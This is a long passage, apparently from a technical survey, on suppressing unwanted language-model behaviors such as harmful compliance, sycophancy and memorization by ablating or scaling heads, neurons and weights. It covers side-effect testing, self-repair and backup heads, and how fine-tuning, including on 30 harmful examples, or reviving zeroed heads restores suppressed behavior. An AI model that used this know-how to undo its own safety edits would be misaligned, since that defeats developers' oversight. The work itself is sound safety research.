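If the original value is 10 and the autoencoder reproduces it as 9, the missing part is 1. If an edit lowers the reproduction to 6, adding back the missing 1 gives the model 7. O'Brien and colleagues used this correction, so reproduction error can't explain the losses they measured. Without the correction, the error affects both hard and soft changes to features, but not edits made directly to heads, neurons or weights.

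### A test plan

A developer can look for collateral loss with four tests, using examples that played no part in choosing the edit:

1. Compare the edited and original models' predictions on a retain set.
2. Run broad benchmarks, including some that require written answers.
3. Count refusals of harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the unwanted behavior.
4. Measure the desirable behavior closest to the one being suppressed.

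The usual measure for the retain set is KL divergence:

**KL = sum over possible next tokens of p · log(p ÷ q)**

where p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the edited model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original model gives them 90 and 10 percent and the edited model gives them 70 and 30 percent, the divergence is about 0.12. The favored token is the same in both models, so a test that checks only the favored answer would miss this change.

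Divergence can also rise before accuracy falls. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a steering experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. As steering strength rose from 10 to 25, divergence grew from 0.019 to 0.117, but the model's score on questions it had to answer from memory stayed close to the original 31.6 percent. At strength 40, divergence reached 0.303 and the score fell to 28.2 percent. A random vector produced about 60 percent as much divergence at each end of this range, so a large part of the divergence depended little on the steering direction.

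Benchmarks show whether the changes matter, but only for the abilities they cover. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that an edit can pass the tests used to limit its side effects and still damage text prediction or school mathematics. It also warns that results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free writing.

Tests of harmless requests should include prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which contain alarming words but are harmless. They should also include ordinary questions about the affected subject. Orgad and colleagues' pruned Llama, for example, usually refused harmless financial questions.

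Suppressing a model's original answer is weak evidence that an edit is selective, so a random control is useful here too. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that random features, matched by number and layer, suppressed the original answer 74 to 88 percent of the time in most subjects. They almost never produced the intended new answer.

### Comparing interventions at equal suppression

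An intervention can appear to have few side effects simply because it does little. These invented numbers show how this can mislead a developer:

| Invented example | Unwanted behavior | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80% | 70% |
| Remove 10 heads (default) | 20% | 66% |
| Halve 40 heads (default) | 50% | 69% |
| Multiply the same 40 heads by 0.2 | 20% | 61% |

At the default settings, scaling lowers accuracy by one point and removal lowers it by four. But when both reduce the unwanted behavior to 20 percent, scaling lowers accuracy by nine points. Dividing the accuracy loss by the amount of suppression at the default setting would underestimate this loss. Scaling loses one point there for a 30-point reduction in the behavior, which suggests a loss of two points for a 60-point reduction. The estimate is too low because the loss grows proportionally faster than the suppression.

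To compare methods fairly, the developer should test each one at several strengths and compare the settings at which they suppress the behavior equally. For removal, this means varying the number of components removed. If one method can't reach the required level of suppression, the developer should report that rather than count its low collateral loss as an advantage. In Gemma 2 9B, Nguyen and colleagues found that one steering method preserved performance but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Another succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time but lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent.

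Giving both methods the same strength setting doesn't solve the problem. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows that the same setting can change activations by very different amounts in different layers and models.

In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, how well clamping the feature compared with another method depended on the clamp value. The other method, which makes 64 attention heads focus on a safety instruction, raised refusals of harmful requests to 91.6 percent, with an MMLU score of 56.3 percent. Clamping the feature to 12 gave a much lower MMLU score of 36.0 percent. Clamping it to 10 gave nearly the same refusal rate as the attention method (90.7 percent), a slightly better MMLU score (58.6 percent), and fewer refusals of harmless requests (40.6 percent against 56.4 percent).

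But two methods that suppress a behavior equally well on one test may differ on another. When jailbreaks were spread over several messages, 67.7 percent succeeded with the attention method, compared with 55.9 percent on the unedited model and 42.7 percent with the feature clamped to 10. The developer therefore has to match the methods' suppression on the kind of attack that matters most.

Some features also cause less disturbance than others for the same effect. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used statistics available before any steering to predict which features would steer cleanly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy. The two groups had almost the same average effect on the model's output. The best predictor varied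 between models, so a developer would have to refit the predictions for each one.

### Removing heads to reduce memorization

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which can expose private or copyrighted text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) reduced this copying by removing attention heads that seemed unnecessary for ordinary text.

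Each head had an on/off gate trained with the straight-through method. The training penalized every head left on and any rise in the model's loss on ordinary text. It used no examples chosen for being memorized, so the search didn't target memorization directly.

To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a memorized passage and counted the passage as recalled only if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The model generated its most likely token at each step. The results for randomly selected heads are averages over five selections.

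| Model and heads removed | Passages recalled | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, none of 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2-XL, 729 selected | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2-XL, 729 random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B, none of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 selected | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B, none of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 selected | 3,500 | 6.73 |
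| Pythia 6.9B, 374 random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

In GPT-2-XL, removing random heads reduced recall more than removing the selected ones, but it ruined the model's ability to predict text. Random removal would have looked better if only recall had been measured. In the two Pythia models, removing the selected heads gave better results on both measures.

The recall counts for removing random heads from GPT-2-XL may be wrong. The researchers report the same counts for removing 729 random heads and for removing 558 in a separate experiment, at all three prompt lengths, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The large difference in perplexity doesn't depend on these counts.

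The improvement in perplexity is also less reassuring than it seems, because the gates may have adapted the model to Wikipedia's style. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and the researchers chose the heads using other text from the same collection. In the separate experiment, they chose heads using LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Removing 558 heads from GPT-2-XL reduced recall to 1,133 passages and barely changed LAMBADA accuracy, which was 61.3 percent before and 61.5 percent after.

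The two searches selected different heads, and the researchers tested each pruned model only on the benchmark used to choose its heads. The results don't show whether the model pruned for WikiText still does well on LAMBADA, or the reverse. The researchers also did not test factual recall, reasoning over long texts, mathematics, coding or following instructions. Removing 61 percent of a model's heads could easily harm some of these abilities.

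The test of memorization is strict too, so it may exaggerate how much the model has forgotten. A model that predicts each token of a memorized 32-token passage correctly 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce the whole passage in about 10 percent of cases. That is close to the 8.5 percent that the pruned GPT-2-XL achieved. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts, random sampling or deliberate attacks might still recover the text.

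Other measurements suggest that pruning did affect memorized text more than ordinary text. In GPT-2-XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorized passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other passages. The model had become much less certain about memorized text. The researchers don't establish which change inside the model caused this.

### When useful behavior shares the same weights

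Changing an answer for a good reason is the desirable behavior closest to sycophancy. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether a model can lose its sycophancy and keep this behavior. They compared how models respond to a user's unsupported claim and to the same claim from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook.

Commercial models that resisted users also tended to resist reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus would look clearly better on a test of sycophancy alone. But when a reliable source offered a warranted correction, Opus accepted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet.

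To find out whether the two behaviors share weights, the researchers used Orgad and colleagues' scoring method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from a user. The retain set contained 256 general instructions and 256 factual questions without pressure. Neither set included claims from reliable sources. The researchers then zeroed 1,000 weights in each model, roughly one in ten million of those the method could have removed.

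The last two rows of the table show how far a claim moved the model toward the suggested answer, measured as a change in log-odds.

| | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to the user on new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 57.0% | 57.7% | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Trivia accuracy | 62.4% | 61.6% | 39.6% | 40.2% |
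| Shift toward a user's wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Shift toward a reliable source's correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning reduced sycophancy and did little damage on most benchmarks, but it also made both models less responsive to good corrections. Llama's useful shift in response to these corrections fell by 53 percent, while its harmful, sycophantic shift fell by only 35 percent. In Qwen, the useful shift fell by 25 percent and the harmful one by 42 percent.

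If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 percent before the reliable source supplies it, a shift of 6.14 raises that probability to about 82 percent, but a shift of 2.86 raises it to only 15 percent. A developer who had tested only sycophancy and general benchmarks would have missed this loss in Llama.

The models kept their general ability to learn from a prompt, and could still work out the meaning of made-up category labels from a few examples about as well as before. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices barely changed sycophancy, so the effect came from the particular weights the researchers had selected.

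The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the weights selected this way, 38.8 percent in Llama and 30.2 percent in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. Weights selected for trivia questions overlapped with the sycophancy weights by only about 1 percent, while repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 84.7 percent in Llama and 69.9 percent in Qwen. Sycophancy and the response to reliable sources therefore share some of their weights but not all.

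A retain set that includes warranted corrections might therefore protect some of the useful behavior, but Shapira and colleagues did not try this. They expect separating the two behaviors will probably require targeted training, because the two are entangled in the model's current representations.

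## Testing whether other components compensate

Removing a component can have little effect because another component already did the same job (*redundancy*) or because of self-repair. Either may help explain why almost all refusals remained when Srivastava and Panda zeroed up to 20 attention heads linked to refusal.

Self-repair also matters when choosing whether to remove a component or scale it down. If other components compensate only when a component is removed completely, scaling it down might avoid self-repair. The evidence on this comes mostly from small models doing simple tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

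### Backup heads and the hydra effect

The best-documented case of compensation is in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called *name movers*, produce much of the increase in the score for "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are removed.

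In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the model's margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one.

| | Unedited model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers had supplied 2.52 of the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. Gong and colleagues credit the backup heads with the recovery, but by their own numbers these heads supplied only about half of it. The backup heads added 1.11, and the other 133 heads added 1.17 by switching from a net push toward the wrong name to a net push toward the right one. The heads' contributions don't add up exactly to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute.

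Removing the backups along with the name movers had a much larger effect:

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Testing heads one at a time would therefore underestimate the whole group's importance by about half. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half the margin remained, and the model still scored the right name above the wrong one on 71 percent of prompts.

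Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported self-repair between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B language model, which they named the *hydra effect*. Part of their explanation was that late MLP layers normally cancel some of what earlier layers write. When an earlier layer contributes less, there is less to cancel, so the final output changes less than expected.

### How complete the repair is

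Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of a narrow task like name completion. They also made a less drastic edit than removing a whole layer, removing one attention head at a time. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text.

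They first calculated the head's *direct effect*, meaning how much its output raises the score of the correct next token without passing through any later component. They then compared the loss of this direct effect with the actual change in the score:

**self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect**

Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5 and replacing its output reduces that effect to zero. If nothing else changed, the score would fall by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

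In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated for the loss when a head was removed. Self-repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It was almost absent on some tokens, while on others it could exceed the head's original direct effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a head with 60 percent average self-repair will eliminate 40 percent of its effect on any particular prompt.

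Self-repair even occurred in the last layer of Pythia models, where no head or MLP layer comes afterwards to compensate. The cause is normalization. Before calculating token scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer,

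**change in score = (S ÷ S′ − 1) · original score + (S ÷ S′) · change in direct effect**

For example, a correct token might have a score of 10, of which a head directly contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes S ÷ S′ equal to 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2 percent change in the divisor offsets 38 percent of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects. They illustrate this with a head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect clearly. On the 2 percent of tokens where this head mattered most, replacing its output with a resampled one lowered the normalization divisor in 91 percent of cases. Replacing it with an average lowered the divisor in 99 percent of cases, and replacing it with zero did so every time.

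A developer can check for this by recording the divisors in the unedited model and reusing them in the edited one. When Gong and colleagues did this for the name task, the backup heads kept 81 percent of the increase in their effect, so most of the backup response in that circuit has some other cause.

Some of the remaining self-repair comes from MLP neurons that partly erase the output of earlier components. Only a few of these neurons matter on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts, so a fixed list made from a small set of examples would probably miss many of them.

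### Conditional co-ablation

A backup head can be hard to find in an unedited model because its output may affect the answer only when the main heads are missing. In that case, removing the head or slightly changing its output has no effect on the unedited model's answer, so its ordinary importance score is the same as an irrelevant head's. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever researchers measure each component separately in the unedited model.

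Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, measures every head twice:

1. Choose the primary heads, which are the ones the developer plans to remove.
2. Remove each of the other heads in turn from the unedited model, and record how much the output changes.
3. Remove all the primary heads together, and use this model as the new baseline.
4. Remove each of the other heads in turn from the new baseline, and record the change again.
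5. Rank the heads by the increase:

**score = effect with the primary heads removed − effect with them in place**

The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the primary heads are there. In this invented example, only head B is a backup:

| | Effect with primary heads in place | Effect with primary heads removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
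| Head B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Head C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

A ranking based only on the second measurement would put head A first.

To measure an effect, Gong and colleagues look at the scores of all possible next tokens:

**effect = sum over tokens of p · (change in the token's score − average change)²**

Here p is the unedited model's probability for the token, and the average change is weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting the average removes any change shared by all the scores, which wouldn't affect the model's predictions. The results are then averaged over prompts. The prompts need no labels because the calculation doesn't use the right answer.

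The test is fast enough to run routinely. With 48 prompts on one GPU, it took about six seconds for GPT-2 Small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

#### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues compared rankings of the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small that are not name movers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

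| How the heads are ranked | Requires removing the primary heads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head alone | No | 0.60 |
| Best score based on gradients | No | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | No | 0.93 |
| Effect after removing the primary heads | Yes | 0.76 |
| Increase in effect (conditional co-ablation) | Yes | 0.94 |
| Effect afterwards ÷ effect before | Yes | 0.98 |

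Conditional co-ablation was much better at finding backup heads than the usual importance scores, but hardly better than checking which heads tend to be active together with the name movers. Real backup heads can evidently be detected in the unedited model, even if a perfectly inactive one could not. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked heads are all backups. The top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top 20 included about six.

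Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which could favor a method that also removes them. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five inactive name-moving heads using only measurements from the unedited model. The method did just as well on that list, with an AUC of 0.98.

The result depends on choosing the right primary heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Using these groups as the primary heads gave an average AUC of only 0.40. An incomplete list did little harm, since a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. But adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Starting with a few well-supported heads therefore seems safer for this method than starting with a long list of less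 certain ones.

#### Checking that the heads carry the repair

A head's effect can grow after an ablation even if the head accounts for little of the recovery. To check, one can remove the primary heads and hold the suspected backup heads at their outputs from the unedited model. This preserves the backups' normal contribution but prevents them from changing in response to the ablation. If the behavior is weaker than it was when the backups could change, their response was helping to sustain it.

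In GPT-2 Small, holding the eight known backups fixed lowered the margin by another 0.57. Holding the method's top eight fixed lowered it by 0.90, while holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. A larger loss doesn't always mean a better selection. The eight heads most correlated with the name movers gave a loss of 1.97, but when removed together with the name movers, they matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely than the method's top eight did.

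Holding the other components' outputs fixed also helps separate self-repair from redundancy. If the behavior survives the intervention, the other components' normal contributions were enough to produce it without any change in them, so self-repair isn't needed to explain the result.

#### Using the test on other behaviors

The evidence is weaker when the backups are not already known. Gong and colleagues tested the method on *induction heads*, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters. They removed each model's top four induction heads and then ten more heads that the method selected. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads.

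But choosing the ten heads with the largest individual effects did more damage than the new method in three of the eight models, and one gradient-based score did slightly better than the new method on average. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 Small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did. The scores therefore contain some information about self-repair, but the top-ranked heads are best treated as candidates to check.

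For an unwanted behavior, the primary heads would be the ones a developer has already decided to suppress. After ranking the other heads, the developer could hold the top candidates fixed and measure the behavior again, for example by the margin between complying and refusing. If those candidates account for much of the repair, the developer could suppress them too.

Widening the edit this way can do more harm to the model's other abilities. Gong and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 Small's predictions on unrelated text changed when they removed the name movers and eight more heads. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.09 when those eight were the known backups, 0.14 when they were the method's top eight, and 0.86 when they were the next eight on the list. Working down a ranking until the behavior disappears could therefore harm unrelated predictions.

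### Do the other components respond, or just stop being opposed?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components already counteract the signal in the unedited model, in proportion to its strength. On this account, weakening the signal also weakens the opposition to it, which can look like a repair without any backup component switching on.

To test whether other components compensate, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to several values and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict.

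They placed the values on the dose scale introduced earlier, written λ, which runs from 1 (the normal value) to −1 (the value on the opposite statement). The contribution E of a later component then roughly follows a straight line:

**E = own + γ · λ**

Here *own* is what the component contributes independently of the core neurons, and γ is how strongly it responds to them. A component is a *counterweight* if its γ is negative, meaning it offsets part of the core signal, and a *relay* if its γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

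A counterweight can look exactly like a backup. Suppose own is 0.4 and γ is −0.3. In the unedited model, where λ is 1, the component contributes only 0.1 and seems almost inactive. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.4, four times as much, even though γ has stayed the same and nothing has switched on.

#### The evidence for a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components, mostly MLP neurons, that the core neurons could influence. They found that 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron's contribution, summed over true and false statements, changed from −2.1 to +1.1 when the core neurons took their values from the opposite statements. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers looked only at components linked to words such as "true" and "false".

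They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted the results even better, so the data support a smooth response more than an exactly straight one, and they are evidence against a sharp switch within this range. Beyond −1, the response leveled off and the formula no longer held.

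The models' weights also partly predicted which components would respond. In each model, later components tended to respond more strongly when the direction they are sensitive to more closely matched the core neuron's output direction (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.82). A developer could use this match to shortlist components before removing anything, but it doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay.

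In the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change. Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate is compatible with this result, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with its value on another statement doesn't necessarily do so.

#### Where the two accounts disagree

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name task in GPT-2 Small. They changed two of the name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest, a head already known to suppress names that the model is about to repeat, had a γ of −0.89, seven times as large as the next. This head isn't one of the eight backups, so it belongs to the 133 other heads whose combined contribution changed from −0.77 to 0.39. Reduced opposition from this head may explain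 a good part of that change.

The accounts agree less about another head, the sixth in layer 10. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of an inactive backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in the same head.

Differences between the experiments could explain this. Gong and colleagues zeroed three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two and stayed within the range of normal values. With another choice of comparison values, Ahmad and colleagues did find a reliable response in all ten heads. They also accept that some components might respond only after an ablation, which their results don't rule out.

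### What this means for partial scaling

Scaling a component down should have different effects under the two accounts. In a hypothetical case, a head supplies 4 points of a behavior's margin, and other components make up 2 of those points when it is removed. The compensation either grows in proportion to the loss or begins only after half the head's output is gone.

| Share of the head's output removed | Loss from the head | Net loss if compensation is proportional | Net loss if compensation starts at 50% |
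|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If other components compensate only after a large loss, halving the head's output suppresses the behavior as much as removing the head, and probably does less collateral damage. If they compensate in proportion to the loss, halving the output suppresses the behavior only half as much as removing the head.

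Gong and colleagues' measurements fit the proportional pattern better. They scaled down all three name movers in steps, and after each step measured how much the margin fell when they also removed a backup head.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Margin | Average further loss from removing one backup head |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
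| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The backup heads became more important in almost equal steps, starting with the first 25 percent reduction in the name movers. Halving the name movers lowered the margin by 63 percent as much as removing them did, somewhat more than the 50 percent expected if the effect were proportional. The margin after full removal is a little higher than the 2.29 that Gong and colleagues report elsewhere for the same removal, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

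In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, zeroing heads worked, but halving them barely affected compliance. Neither proportional nor delayed compensation explains this. If compensation were proportional, halving the heads would have about half the effect of removing them, and if it were delayed, more than half. A threshold in the model's choice between complying and refusing remains a better explanation.

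#### The same multiplier can be a different dose on each prompt

The dose scale shows a further problem with multipliers. As before, an imposed value v gives a dose of λ = 2 · (m − v) ÷ Δ. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, so the midpoint m is 3. Then Δ is 1 − 5 = −4 for a harmful request and 5 − 1 = 4 for a harmless one.

| Change to the neuron | Value on a harmful request | Dose | Value on a harmless request | Dose |
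|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplied by 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Multiplied by 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Set to zero | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Set to the midpoint | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

On a harmful request, multiplying the neuron's activation by 0.6 brings it to the neutral point. Multiplying it by 0.2 brings it to its normal value for a harmless request, and setting it to zero moves it past that value. Zero is outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues' formula held, so we can't rely on the formula to predict how later components will respond.

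On a harmless request, the same multipliers push the dose above 1, making the neuron's value even more typical of harmless requests than usual. Only setting the neuron to the midpoint is neutral for both harmful and harmless requests. A developer who wants to remove the neuron's information about harmfulness with as little other disturbance as possible should therefore consider the midpoint before trying zero or a multiplier.

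Suppose a counterweight with a γ of −0.3 responds to this neuron. On the harmful request, multiplying the neuron by 0.6 lowers the dose by 1, so the counterweight's contribution rises by 0.3. On the harmless request, the formula's estimate is a fall of 0.06, though a dose of 1.2 is slightly outside the tested range. Measuring compensation only on harmful requests would miss this decrease.

The example uses harmful requests only as an illustration. Ahmad and colleagues tested their formula on true-or-false verdicts and name completion, and left refusal and unlearning for future work. A developer can test the formula by setting the suppressed component to several points between its two normal values and measuring the strongest later components at each setting.

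### Redundancy in sycophancy

Redundancy may make sycophancy hard to remove even without self-repair. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three motives for agreeing with a user: keeping the conversation warm, winning approval through flattery, and avoiding conflict. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure, each with instructions to adopt one of these motives or none. The answers were often hard to tell apart, but a simple classifier identified the motive perfectly from the model's activations.

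For each motive, the researchers found the directions in the residual stream that best captured its difference from neutral behavior. They added eight of these directions to a neutral run, or removed such directions from a sycophantic one. In the last column, 0 percent is the effect of removing random directions and 100 percent is the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

| Motive | Share of the behavior that adding the directions produced | Effect of removing the directions |
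|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 86% | 6.3% |
| Approval | 98% | 0.8% |
| Conflict avoidance | 40% | 1.2% |

For approval-seeking, adding the directions was almost enough to produce the behavior, but removing them had almost no effect. A developer who tested an edit only by adding directions could therefore badly overestimate the effect of removing them. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents each motive redundantly. All three motives also share a strong common direction, so the differences between them are a small part of what the model represents.

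However, the experiment removed the directions at only one layer and only from the last token of the prompt. Later layers could still have used information from earlier tokens, so removing the directions everywhere might have a larger effect. The experiment also doesn't show whether other components changed their output in response.

It also does not show that several attention heads can replace one another. The three motives relied largely on the same heads, and only warmth used some specialized ones. Testing whether those heads have substitutes would require removing them separately and together, then repeating the joint removal with the remaining heads held at their original outputs.

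## Making the change last

A developer can suppress a behavior, test the edited model thoroughly and still lose the change later. Someone may run the model without the hook that applies the change. Further training may restore the component that the developer edited. Or further training may teach other components to produce the behavior while the edited one stays as it was. (Self-repair also involves other components, but it happens at once and needs no training.)

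Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without a hook. Saving a constant gate into the weights prevents this. It protects the change much less against further training, and the amount of protection depends on which matrices the edit changed.

### What training does to an edited head

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If the gradient is zero, the weight does not change.

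A head with output block W adds o = W·z to the residual stream. The value matrix V computes z from x̄, the attention-weighted average of the vectors the head reads, so o = W·V·x̄. If d is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, the chain rule gives

**gradient for W = d · (V·x̄)ᵀ**

**gradient for V = (Wᵀ·d) · x̄ᵀ**

The symbol ᵀ swaps rows and columns, which makes no difference when every quantity is a single number. W and V each appear in the other's gradient.

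Suppose W and V are both 2, x̄ is 3 and d is −0.5. Because d is negative, more output from this head would lower the loss. In a real model d would change with the output, but we keep it fixed here to simplify the arithmetic.

| Edit | W | V | Head's output | Gradient for W | Gradient for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 12 | −3 | −3 |
| Output block halved | 1 | 2 | 6 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Output block zeroed | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
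| Both zeroed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing only the output block removes the head's contribution but leaves W with the same gradient as before. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first training step moves W from 0 to 0.03. The gradient for V is then nonzero too, so the whole head learns again from the second step.

When W and V are both zero, the gradient of each contains a factor of zero, so neither matrix can change. The query and key matrices can't change either, because their gradients pass through W and V. The head therefore stays disabled however long training lasts.

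A halved matrix W is the easiest to restore, because training can double it again without being given the factor. Training can also leave W halved and double V, the matrix it is multiplied by, since only their product matters. A developer who checks only whether W has kept its edited value would miss this.

Permanently disabling a head is harder in real models than in the example. In models whose heads share value matrices, zeroing V disables every head that uses it. Some models, including Qwen 2.5, also add a constant to the values, and W still has a gradient unless the developer zeroes that constant too. Anyone who wants to restore the head can set V and W to small random numbers and train from there.

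Training with adapters can revive a dead head, depending on which matrices have adapters. An adapter is a pair of small matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix, so only B and A are trained. Usually B starts at zero and A starts with random values. An adapter on a layer's combined output matrix also covers the dead head's block. The working heads give B a gradient, and as soon as B changes, the dead head's block is no longer zero. If the value matrix also has an adapter, the head can start learning again. But if only the query and value matrices have adapters, a zeroed output block stays frozen at zero, so zeroing that block alone is enough to keep the head dead.

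Similarly, an MLP neuron can regrow if the developer zeroes only the vector it adds to the residual stream, but not if the developer also zeroes the weights that compute its activation. A single zeroed weight can usually regrow because the weights before and after it still work, so it receives a gradient.

The model can relearn the behavior even if a head stays dead permanently. The outputs of all heads in a layer are added together, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's output is the same. If more output in some direction would lower the loss, training pushes the other heads in the layer toward supplying it, and any head that reads the necessary information can learn to do so. Heads and MLP layers elsewhere in the model can learn it too.

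If further training brings the behavior back, a developer can check whether the edited weights or other components are responsible by repeating the training with the edited weights frozen. If the behavior still returns, training has rebuilt it in other components.

### How quickly suppressed behavior returns

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, an early study of relearning, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed far more of each model than most safety edits do. They trained small models to label names of people, places and organizations in text, pruned the half of the neurons most closely associated with place names, and then trained the models on the same task again. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, pruning reduced the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. The score recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

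The pruned neurons were mostly in later layers, but after retraining, the concept appeared in earlier layers. Many of the neurons that came to represent it had already responded to related words. Retraining seems to have rebuilt the ability elsewhere in the model.

Recovery in two passes doesn't show that much of the ability had survived, since the models had needed only three passes to learn the task in the first place. The choice of neurons also may not have been very precise, since removing the same number of random neurons from DistilGPT2 hurt performance more than removing the chosen ones.

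Orgad and colleagues brought back harmful responses with much less data. They fine-tuned their pruned models on 30 harmful requests with compliant answers, and an automated grader then rated many of the pruned models' responses almost as harmful as those of unpruned models given the same fine-tuning.

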